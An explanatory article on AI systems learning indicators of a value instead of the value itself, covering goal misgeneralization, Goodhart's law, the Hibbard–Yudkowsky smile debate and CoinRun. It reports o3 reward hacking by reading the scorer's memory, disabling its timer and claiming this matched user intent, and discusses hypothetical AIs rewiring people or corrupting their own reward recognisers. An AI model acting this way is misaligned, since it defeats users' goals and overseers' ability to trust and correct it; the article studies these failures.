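# AI goals that track indicators of a value instead of the value itself

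## What is the difference between a value and an indicator of it?

An underlying value is something people care about for its own sake, such as a person being happy. An indicator is something observable that usually accompanies the value and that people use to judge whether it is present. Nobody can observe another person's happiness directly, so friends judge it by smiles, and researchers use answers to survey questions about life satisfaction. Doctors use blood pressure and cholesterol to judge how healthy a patient is likely to stay.

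The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because developers build AI systems mostly by training them. A computer scores what the system does, then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score has to depend on something a computer can detect, and a smile or a rating is much easier to detect than happiness or help. So a system may come out of training with the indicator as its goal, and its developers may not notice because the indicator and the value nearly always occur together.

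The oldest example in this debate is happiness, whose indicators include smiles and reported satisfaction. For health, the indicators include biomarkers, which are measurable quantities in the body such as blood pressure. For helpfulness, the indicator is the approval of raters. Companies that build chatbots pay people to score answers, train a second model (a reward model) to predict those scores, and then train the chatbot to give answers for which the reward model predicts a high score. These indicators are reasonable, since happy people tend to smile and raters mostly prefer answers that help them.

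Reward is the number that training uses to make some behaviour more likely, but the trained system may not pursue reward itself. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares this to evolution, which selected humans for the number of their descendants but produced creatures who care more about food and love. What a system pursues depends on its goal concept, the category it uses to sort outcomes into those that count as achieving its goal and those that don't. ("Pursue" means only that this category governs which actions the system picks, and implies nothing about whether the system feels anything.) The training distribution is the range of situations the system encounters during training.

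### Where the two goals come apart

An indicator can be present or absent, and so can the value, which gives four kinds of case. For smiles and happiness they look like this:

| | The person is happy | The person is not happy |
|---|---|---|
| **The person smiles** | A child opens a birthday present | A guest smiles out of pity at a host's failed joke |
| **The person does not smile** | A violinist plays a favourite piece with a still face | A mourner weeps at a funeral |

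*Spontaneous vs. Posed smiles* (Mandal and Ouarti, 2016) mentions the smile of pity as one reason for building software that separates felt smiles from deliberate ones.

A system with the goal concept "people smile" counts everything in the top row as success, while a system with the goal concept "people are happy" counts everything in the left column. The two systems agree about the child and the mourner but disagree about the guest and the violinist. The value and the indicator can also differ in the other pairs. A drug can improve a blood test without making the patient healthier, and a rater can mark down a correct answer because it is unwelcome.

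People adopt an indicator because it usually agrees with the value, and for the same reason, training data come mostly from cases where the two agree. Suppose the makers train on 10,000 scenes and give one point for each correct verdict on whether the person is happy. If 9,900 of the scenes are like the birthday or the funeral, where smiles and happiness agree, a system that looks for happiness scores 100% and a system that looks for smiles scores 99%. Training seldom finds a perfect system, and if it stops at any system within one percentage point of the best score, the result could have either goal concept.

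Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. They consider a system that trains on many separate situations, or levels, and they compare a true goal $R$ with a proxy goal $\tilde R$, which plays the part of the indicator. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the score that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect in level $\theta$ under goal $R$. A level is "non-distinguishing" when

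$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, when every policy that does best by the proxy also does best by the true goal. Training in such a level can never penalise perfect pursuit of the proxy.

Now suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the two goals, all scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each level that distinguishes the goals and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training accepts it. After release, the share of situations that distinguish the goals may change to $\beta$, which could be close to 1. If the policy can fall short by more than $C$ in each of those situations, its average loss can exceed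 $\beta C$.

This shows only that the wrong goal can survive training. Whether it does depends on which goal the system learns more easily, which has to be tested by experiment. In one experiment, a simulated mouse earned reward for reaching cheese that nearly always sat in the top left corner of a maze. Under standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner in new mazes unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually sat with the cheese, it was enough to separate the two in about 1% of the training mazes. A different training method, which favours mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, needed fewer of these mazes.

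Image classifiers raise the same problem. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a toy case in which every picture of a smiling person has "happy" written across it and every other picture has "sad". Because the expression and the text always match, the pictures cannot show whether the reward is for faces or for text. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs that includes all four combinations of smiling or not smiling with a faint or strong watermark. There the classifier is supposed to find the smile, and the watermark is a false sign of it. Whether something is an indicator depends on what people care about, so a smile can be an indicator of happiness or, for people who want a smile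 detector, the target itself.

### A true statement that misleads

Suppose a system trained on smiles uses the word "happy" for its goal concept. When its makers ask what it wants, it answers, "I want people to be happy." The answer is true in the system's sense of the word, but it reassures the makers because they understand the word in their own sense.

Further conversation may not reveal whether an AI's goal is happiness or an indicator of it, such as smiling. The AI will say that a child should enjoy a party and that a mourner is not happy, just as a system with the right goal would, because the two concepts agree in ordinary cases. To find the difference, someone has to ask about a case like a drug that keeps a miserable person smiling, and few people think to ask that when the AI has just said it wants them to be happy.

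The story assumes that the system's words describe its goal. A language model has learned "happy" from human writing, so its use of the word may match everyone else's while something else steers its actions. The listener may then learn little about the goal from the sentence, which is why researchers compare models' self-reports with their behavior.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists had a related problem with indicators in the 1970s. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so several targeted the quantity of money instead. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, later a chief adviser to the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly the measures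 the banks had targeted.

Goodhart stated this as a law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first paper to contain the law. Goodhart meant it as a throwaway line and says that he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on audits of British universities, where she wrote that a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". The Cambridge mathematician McIntyre (2000), who traced the law's history, notes that Strathern was following a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin.

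The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same conclusion in the mid-1970s through his work on evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. This goes beyond Goodhart's law because it predicts that the indicator will stop being informative and that the schooling or policing it measures will also get worse.

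One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught undereducated children and were paid according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, they replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. By that definition, they had succeeded. Campbell thought achievement tests might be good indicators under normal teaching, and he granted that the evidence for his law was mostly anecdotal.

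Both laws are best read as tendencies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that are called Goodhart's law. In each of them, effort spent on raising the indicator can add cases to the table's cell where the indicator is present and the value is not. A survey taken before that effort would not have included these cases.

### Construct validity

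Psychologists had by then worried for decades about whether tests measure what their makers claim. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the standard account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or cheerfulness, that researchers suppose people have and expect test performance to reflect. Construct validity is how well a test captures the construct. They give the example of hunger, which a researcher can define as the time since an animal last ate. Anyone who uses the word to mean the body's need for food will reject this definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

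Because a construct can't be observed directly, researchers judge whether a test measures it by looking at how the test's scores correlate with other measures. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that may measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fellow students and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. These results are encouraging, but the test might instead measure academic ambition. If it did, its scores should also correlate with social class and career aims, and in the example they barely do. Psychologists now call agreement with related measures convergent validity and the lack of agreement with unrelated ones discriminant validity. In AI research, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies both concepts to tests of abilities such as reasoning in language models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats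 a model's capability as a construct that several benchmarks indicate imperfectly.

Cronbach and Meehl also explain why makers cannot solve the problem by training on the one true sign of happiness. For most constructs, no such sign exists. People first judged temperature by touch, then found that a column of mercury gave steadier results, and eventually trusted the thermometer over touch. They preferred it because its readings fitted a wider body of observation and theory, but neither indicator was what "temperature" meant. Even when a test has been validated, the correlations describe people who had no particular reason to raise their scores, and under Goodhart's law those correlations tend to break down once people have such a reason.

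### Three failures that look alike

If a system produces smiles without happiness, saying that it "optimised the wrong thing" could describe any of three different faults. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 to reward machines for observed human happiness, and part of the dispute over his proposal is about which of these faults it would lead to.

The example of an unhappy guest who smiles out of pity helps distinguish three problems. If the grader, meaning whatever computes the score, rewards the smile, the makers chose a poor indicator. If the grader correctly withholds the reward but the system treats the smile as a success, the system has learned the wrong boundary between success and failure. If the system can report that the guest is unhappy but still works to produce such smiles, it is knowingly pursuing the indicator.

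With a poor indicator, the system may have learned exactly what the reward taught it. More varied training data will not help and may make things worse, because each reward for a pitying smile reinforces the wrong goal a little more. The mouse experiments avoided this fault because they always rewarded reaching the cheese, wherever it was. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they assume the reward is reliable in cases where the goals lead to different behaviour, and that real reward functions may go wrong in those same cases.

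An agent can learn the wrong boundary even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. In another test, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training was consistent with pursuing either yellow things or lines, so the agent's own biases determined which it pursued. Similarly, a system that learns "smile" from living faces could also count smiles on masks or in photographs.

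An AI may pursue an indicator even when it can tell the indicator apart from the value. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how OpenAI's model o3 responded when asked to write fast code. The model's program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that would have measured its running time. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. When METR then asked o3 whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" all 10 times. METR contrasts this with an older AI that played a boat-racing game and could not have known that it was cheating, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented.

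How often o3 reward hacked varied widely by task. METR caught it doing so in 0.7% of runs across one large collection of tasks, and in every run of one task from another collection. On some tasks o3 consistently claimed that its conduct matched what the user wanted, which looks more like a wrong boundary than the knowing pursuit of a score. METR also says that o3 may treat such tests as games in which unconventional solutions are fair. o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so its behaviour came from earlier training, in which METR thinks cheating probably was rewarded. If that is right, the knowing pursuit of a score began with a poor indicator in training.

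## What did Bill Hibbard propose, and why did Eliezer Yudkowsky object?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2001 that very intelligent machines should have human happiness as their reward. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, published in the periodical *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and much more intelligent ones soon after. He didn't think rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would keep people safe, because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine could find loopholes. He wanted machines to have human happiness as their basic motive, so that they would have no use for loopholes.

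In Hibbard's design, fairly simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers then hard-wire this recogniser into a more intelligent machine as the grader that supplies its reward. When people look and sound happy, the machine becomes more likely to repeat what it did, and when they look and sound unhappy, less likely. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, and those predictions would count as reward too. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth.

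Hibbard warned against reducing all this to one number, such as average happiness. Suppose eight people rate their happiness at 8 out of 10 and two rate theirs at 2. The average is 6.8, and if the two unhappy people die, it rises to 8. He wanted the machine to resemble a mother who values each child and puts her effort where it is most needed. He also thought it would be very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own.

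### The 2004 revision and long-term happiness

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In May 2003 he objected on an email list that a machine built this way could get its reward by giving people a euphoria drug or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work until it could replace people with mannequins and calculated that it would win the resulting fight.

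In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that this described a crude reflex and not an intelligent mind. He thought intelligence consists mainly of a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of actions. An intelligent machine's model would therefore connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later values much more about her. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

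The comparison shows that a learner can start from simple signals and come to care about what those signals indicate, but not that every intelligent learner will. A more accurate model of the world helps a learner predict which actions lead to reward, but it doesn't change what is rewarded. If family life is the best way to get happy expressions, the learner will favour family life, and if a drug works better, the same learner will favour the drug.

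The following year, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard revised the design so that the recogniser was no longer hard-wired, because the world would keep changing, especially once intelligent machines were in it. The revised machine has two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognises as human. The other set learns how to act, and is rewarded by human happiness as the first set currently recognises it.

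In the 2004 paper, Hibbard also dealt with the deaths of unhappy people. The machine would keep counting the dead, at the greatest possible unhappiness. If the greatest possible unhappiness is 0 in the example above, the two deaths lower the average from 6.8 to 6.4 instead of raising it to 8. The machine would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it would concentrate on the people who were worst off. Hibbard thought the details were political questions for an informed public to settle.

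Finally, the machine would give heavy weight to the long term. In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, designers often do this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A machine that receives reward $r_t$ on day $t$ tries to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t$$

Suppose a drug gives a reward of 10 today and −1 on every later day. The discounted sum is $10-\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This is 9 when $\gamma=0.5$, so the drug looks good, but −89 when $\gamma=0.99$. Giving more weight to the long term therefore counts against pleasures that harm people later, as Hibbard intended. It doesn't help with a drug that never wears off. If the recogniser scores the drugged person at 10 every day and a person living a good life at 7, the drug has the higher total for every value of $\gamma$.

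Hibbard's *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008) restated the goal as people's own expressions of long-term life satisfaction rather than short-term euphoria. Very intelligent minds would have to keep relearning how people in general classify humans and their emotions, and would be rewarded for agreeing with those classifications.

### Examples do not fix a category

Yudkowsky's best-known criticism is in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) used Hibbard's 2001 paragraph as an example of technical failure, in which a program runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its programmer thinks it does. He asked whether a network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If it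 did, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might cover the galaxy in molecule-sized smiley faces.

He illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of them, and it classified the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried the network on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

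This story may be apocryphal, as a note in the chapter warns. Yudkowsky says in *Magical Categories* (2008) that he has seen several versions of it and never traced an original source. The argument doesn't depend on the story, because researchers have since produced the same kind of error under controlled conditions. One example is the CoinRun agent described earlier, which learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

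*Magical Categories* sets out the argument with two small collections of data. The first is for training. It has three human smiles, which the trainers label as positive, and eight negative items: four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The AI then becomes superintelligent and meets a second collection of eleven items, which nobody has labelled. These are a fourth smile, two more frowns, two more cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (machines that build things molecule by molecule) and two molecular smiley faces. Here are two ways of classifying everything:

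| | Training label | What the trainers want | Another category that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human smiles** | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| **Frowns and cats** | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| **Boat and car** | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| **Galaxies and nanofactories** | None | Negative | Negative |
| **Molecular smiley faces** | None | Negative | Positive |

Both categories give the right answer on all eleven training items, so the training data provides no basis for choosing between them. Many other categories fit the training data too. A category gives a yes or a no to every item, so there are $2^{11}$, or 2,048, ways to label the second collection, and every one of them fits the first. Real images allow far more categories. A black-and-white, 256-by-256 picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible pictures and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ possible categories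 of picture.

A learner can infer a category from examples only because it favours some categories over others, such as simple ones over complicated ones. Researchers call this preference inductive bias. The category the AI learns depends on this bias, but the correct one depends on what the trainers care about.

Counting the labellings does not by itself show that molecular smiley faces are a danger. Exactly half of the 2,048 labellings reject the fourth human smile, yet ordinary software recognises new smiles very well, so its inductive bias must be good enough for that task. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that the AI's bias will differ from people's judgement on molecular smiley faces in particular.

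Yudkowsky argues that people decide what counts as a smiling face according to what they want, often without noticing. Someone sorting artworks may call the Mona Lisa a smiling face even though it is only paint. The same person would refuse to count paint when choosing a goal for a powerful AI, because the purpose is different. A few labelled photographs may carry very little information about that purpose.

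New technology makes this harder. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a national dispute. Photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody then was on life support. He uses the term "fallacy of magical categories" for expecting a simple word such as "smile" or "good", plus a few examples, to convey all of this.

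Adding molecular smiley faces to the training data as negative examples would deal with those faces, but not with very realistic miniature sculptures of human faces or anything else nobody thought of. The result from Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies to those remaining cases in its most extreme form, because no training situation distinguishes the two goals.

### A perfect smile detector would not be enough

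Yudkowsky argues that the outcome would be a disaster even if the engineers got the AI to classify as smiles exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the design seems to work. Once it has enough power, it can "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

This would be a poor indicator, in the terms of the previous section, whereas the molecular smiley face is a wrongly learned boundary. Let $x$ be everything the recogniser can observe about a person and $f(x)$ the reward it gives. If the AI makes a miserable person look and sound exactly like a happy one, $x$ is the same for both, and so is $f(x)$. Training cannot change that, because $f$ depends only on $x$.

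Talking only about smiles is a little unfair to Hibbard. His recogniser was supposed to detect happiness from voices and body language as well as faces, and he wanted to add predictions of health and wealth. An AI would have to fake more signals to satisfy it, but a superintelligence that could control someone's face could presumably control their voice and posture too. Adding signals would probably keep honest help the easiest way to earn reward for longer, though not necessarily for ever.

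### The exchange of June 2006

Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter in 2006, and Hibbard (2006) replied on 5 June in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's, and that the draft criticised a version of his idea that he had replaced in 2004. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser better than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it.

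Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the book's editors had asked him to name people who held the views he was attacking, and that Hibbard had published his in a journal. He wrote that the problem in the tank story was common to this kind of learning, and that Hibbard had not described an algorithm that avoided it. Even a neural network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, could have learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. He also thought correction would come too late. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can tell it then that they don't count. By the time it can make them, they would far outnumber any human frowns.

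Hibbard made his sharpest objection in a public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). He said that the scenario contradicts itself because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

Yudkowsky answered this in his email of 12 June. A computer can easily tell two images apart by comparing them, but classifying them as wanted or unwanted takes information that isn't in the images. He reversed the tank story to show this. If the makers had wanted a weather detector and used the same photographs with the same labels, but the network had learned to find tanks, they would have called it stupid for confusing tanks with clouds. Yet it would have been doing exactly what the army had hoped for in the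 original story.

So the scenario doesn't contradict itself. The AI can tell smiley faces from humans, but both count as success under its goal. There was a separate, longer argument about whether such an AI would also know that its makers had meant something else, and whether it would act on that knowledge.

In his reply of 15 June, Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human". But he argued that an intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn to agree with them, at least where people agree among themselves. He said that people broadly agree on how to classify things, which is how they understand one another, and that nearly everyone agrees a molecular smiley face is not a human.

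This is a good reply, but it applies to the 2004 design. In the 2001 design, the recogniser stops learning before the superintelligence starts work, and nothing rewards agreement after that. The two men were partly arguing about different designs, because Yudkowsky was defending his criticism of a paragraph from 2001 and Hibbard was answering with a mechanism from 2004.

They also disagreed about reinforcement learning. Hibbard saw it as a general framework that fits evolution, science and human brains, and complained that Yudkowsky was judging it by one type of algorithm. Hibbard added that if Yudkowsky thought it could never produce intelligence, he had no reason to fear it. Yudkowsky did think it was not enough to produce intelligence, but said he was discussing whether a reinforcement learning system would be friendly to people.

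Hibbard had some grounds for complaining about the use of the old version, since he had publicly replaced the hard-wired recogniser two years earlier. He asked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky refused because the later paper had no paragraph that would introduce the idea as clearly, and because he saw no important difference between the two designs. He thought it was legitimate to use a published mistake as a warning. Hibbard repudiated hard-wiring and said he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, but he wasn't sure that hard-wiring would inevitably fail.

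The published chapter kept the 2001 quotation but added a note that linked to Hibbard's reply and described the 2004 proposal as replacing the 2001 one. That seems a reasonable compromise if the revision changes little, but not if it solves the problem.

### Which objections does the revision answer?

The rule about the dead answers the objection about killing unhappy people, at least as long as the machine follows it. Continued learning also helps against the molecular smiley face. If the AI makes a small batch of them, people say that these are not happy humans, the recogniser adjusts, and the AI gets no more reward for making them. In effect, people label the second collection of data after all. In cases like Terri Schiavo's, too, people could argue about the new question and the recogniser could learn whatever they agreed on. Yudkowsky was wrong to see no relevant difference here, since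 the 2001 recogniser stops learning just when unfamiliar cases start to arrive.

The revised design depends on corrections arriving while they can still change what the AI does. Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from harmless to unstoppable too quickly for that. If it gained power slowly, or made its first mistakes on a small scale, the design would have a much better chance of working.

A harder problem is that agreement is an indicator too. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could build tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", and it might classify these as people agreeing with it. The 2004 design is especially vulnerable because it relies on agreement from whatever the system currently recognises as human. If it classifies the speakers as human, their chirps can count as confirmation that they are human, and they may soon outnumber actual people.

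*Magical Categories* takes this further. The AI makes many things that it counts as programmers, all of them saying that hydrogen atoms are happiness. The recogniser learns from them that hydrogen atoms are happy. The AI can then easily collect its reward by making hydrogen.

Whether the AI has a reason to corrupt the recogniser depends on how it evaluates plans. If it judges the future by the recogniser it has today, a universe full of hydrogen scores nothing, so it has no reason to corrupt the recogniser. If it tries to get as much reward as possible from whatever recogniser it will have later, corrupting the recogniser could be its best plan. Hibbard described the machine in the usual terms of reinforcement learning, which fit the second case better, and in that case the revision doesn't remove the danger.

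Similarly, if people outside the AI's control were asked whether a person with a wired face was happy, they would say no, and the recogniser would learn this. But an AI that controls people's faces and voices also controls their answers. The revision can therefore correct a system's mistakes about happiness as long as the people correcting it remain outside its control, but it offers little protection against a system that gains by changing those people.

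### Hibbard's 2012 note

Hibbard eventually reached a similar conclusion about changing people. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted that an AI of the kind he had proposed would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. The error also affected the 2004 and 2008 versions of his proposal. He called it a special case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which Marcus Hutter had described in a 2005 book and Daniel Dewey in the 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*.

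A person might need close friends and a useful job to be satisfied with life. The AI could help them find both, or it could alter their brain until an empty room satisfied them just as well. If altering the brain takes fewer resources and works more reliably, it earns more reward. The recogniser is correct in this case, because a real human really is satisfied. Giving the long term a heavy weight makes altering the brain more attractive, since the change is permanent.

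This differs from the error in the smiley-face case, where no one is satisfied. It also makes it harder to say what counts as an indicator. If people value satisfaction for its own sake, the AI has achieved what they value. Most people would still object, which suggests that they value satisfaction partly as a sign that their lives are going well by their own standards.

In the same note, Hibbard still rejected the claim that his design would fill the galaxy with smiling faces, and said that his admission of the true error had made that argument moot. It was moot for his own design, because he had withdrawn it. But whether examples can specify a category is a question for any recogniser that learns from labelled data, including the reward models used to train chatbots.

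Hibbard's concession was also closer to Yudkowsky's view than the note suggests. The AIs that wire faces into smiles, hand out a euphoria drug or rewire people to enjoy an empty room all get their reward by changing people instead of helping them. In 2003 Hibbard thought a good enough model of long-term happiness would rule this out.

Hibbard replaced the proposal with a different design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's list of his own work, that paper won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute in December 2012, and he became a research associate there the same month. Yudkowsky had been a research fellow at the institute during their exchange.

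## Would a more intelligent system see what its makers meant?

Hibbard objected in 2006 that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person. Richard Loosemore generalized this objection, arguing that intelligence removes the problem. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) claimed that the well-known stories about friendly AIs doing terrible things contradict themselves.

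In one of these stories, from MIRI, a superintelligence has the goal of maximising human happiness and finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars than to build a world that suits them as they are. Loosemore replied that most people would doubt the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

### The argument from coherence

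Loosemore's argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI intelligent enough to be unstoppable knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts fit the world loosely, its information goes out of date, and it has to cut its calculations short.
2. Its makers tell it that the jar plan is violently at odds with what they wanted, and that this points to an error in its design.
3. The story can continue only if the AI answers "I don't care".
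4. An AI that gives this answer treats its conclusion as beyond question, although it knows that its conclusions are fallible.

Loosemore called the assumption behind step 4 the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and thought no coherent mind could combine it with the knowledge in step 1. He blamed the assumption on a picture of AI as a logic engine with written goals and a number to maximise. He preferred a design in which many small parts adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy many weak constraints, so that no single goal statement can ruin everything. He pointed out that nobody had built a human-level machine of the logical kind, while about seven billion human brains worked like the design he preferred. He even expected a logical AI to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself on the safer design.

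He said that none of this assumes an AI would share human values. It assumes only that a very intelligent system would be consistent.

### Two kinds of mistake

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, answered an earlier version of the argument in the 2013 essay *The genie knows but doesn't care*. Bensinger argued that an AI may fully understand what its makers meant and still have no motive to do it.

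The problem with Loosemore's argument is that "error" in step 2 can mean either that the AI believes something false or that it does something its makers don't want. A commenter on Bensinger's essay illustrated the difference with a program that is meant to predict a tennis ball's path and hit the ball with a racket, but always moves the racket out of the way. The program's physics is excellent, but someone gave it a wrong instruction, so better physics would only make it better at avoiding the ball.

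The jar plan can work the same way. Suppose the AI scores plans by what a happiness recogniser will report, and gives the jars 10 and an ordinary good life 7. At first it thinks there is a 10% chance that its makers would object to the jars. When they do object, that chance becomes 100%. The AI has now learned all it can about their wishes, but the scores are still 10 and 7. It can also admit that it is fallible and check whether the jars would really score 10, but the makers' protest has no bearing on that score.

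Loosemore's argument does work for an AI whose goal is to do what its makers meant. Such an AI would be incoherent if it ignored the protest, which is strong evidence that the plan fails by the AI's own standard. But the dispute is about whether the AI has that goal.

Bensinger's main objection to telling an AI to do what people mean is that its makers may have to write the goal before the system can understand it. He expected them to write it into a fairly simple early system, which would then improve itself until it was superintelligent. The later system could understand "do what I mean", but the makers can't consult it about how to build the earlier one. If the early system can't understand the phrase, they have to spell it out using signs that usually go with doing what people mean, which makes the goal an indicator again.

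Alexander Kruel, another critic, argued that an AI has to care about a great deal to work at all, including having accurate beliefs and making plans that succeed, and questioned why it should be harder to make it care about what people mean. In his essay, Bensinger argues that being good at predicting and planning helps with nearly every goal, while being friendly to humans helps with hardly any. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have good reason to keep its skills, but not to correct the goal.

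Loosemore's point about checking is better. Yudkowsky had discussed adding code that compares the AI's goals with what its programmers say they intended, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to check with people before acting would rewire them before asking. The two men seem to have had different rules in mind. Rewiring people would fulfil an instruction to increase their satisfaction, but doing it without asking would break a rule that every action needs their approval, however efficient it was. Loosemore doesn't show how to get an AI to follow the second kind of rule, but he is right that efficiency does not automatically override it.

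### CoinRun: skill without the intended goal

Loosemore's preferred design resembles a neural network more than a logic engine. Neural networks can still learn the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues designed that experiment to separate two kinds of failure. In new levels, an agent may lose its skill and die or get stuck, or it may keep its skill but use it for something other than the goal its makers rewarded. The researchers call the second kind goal misgeneralization.

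An agent running to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it couldn't see it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, gives figures for this comparison. After training on 100,000 levels, its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent that took no account of the coin got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from having partly learned to seek the coin.

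The agent has two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward is coming and an actor that chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference.

Then they made the end wall passable. If the actor had been heading for the place where the critic's estimate was highest, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it and kept running right. The critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although only the coin had ever been rewarded. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic alone would therefore have given the wrong answer.

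In another of their games, an agent pursued the means instead of the end. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing, with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

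More varied training can prevent these failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the CoinRun experiment in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The mazes in the original study needed more variety, since the agent kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

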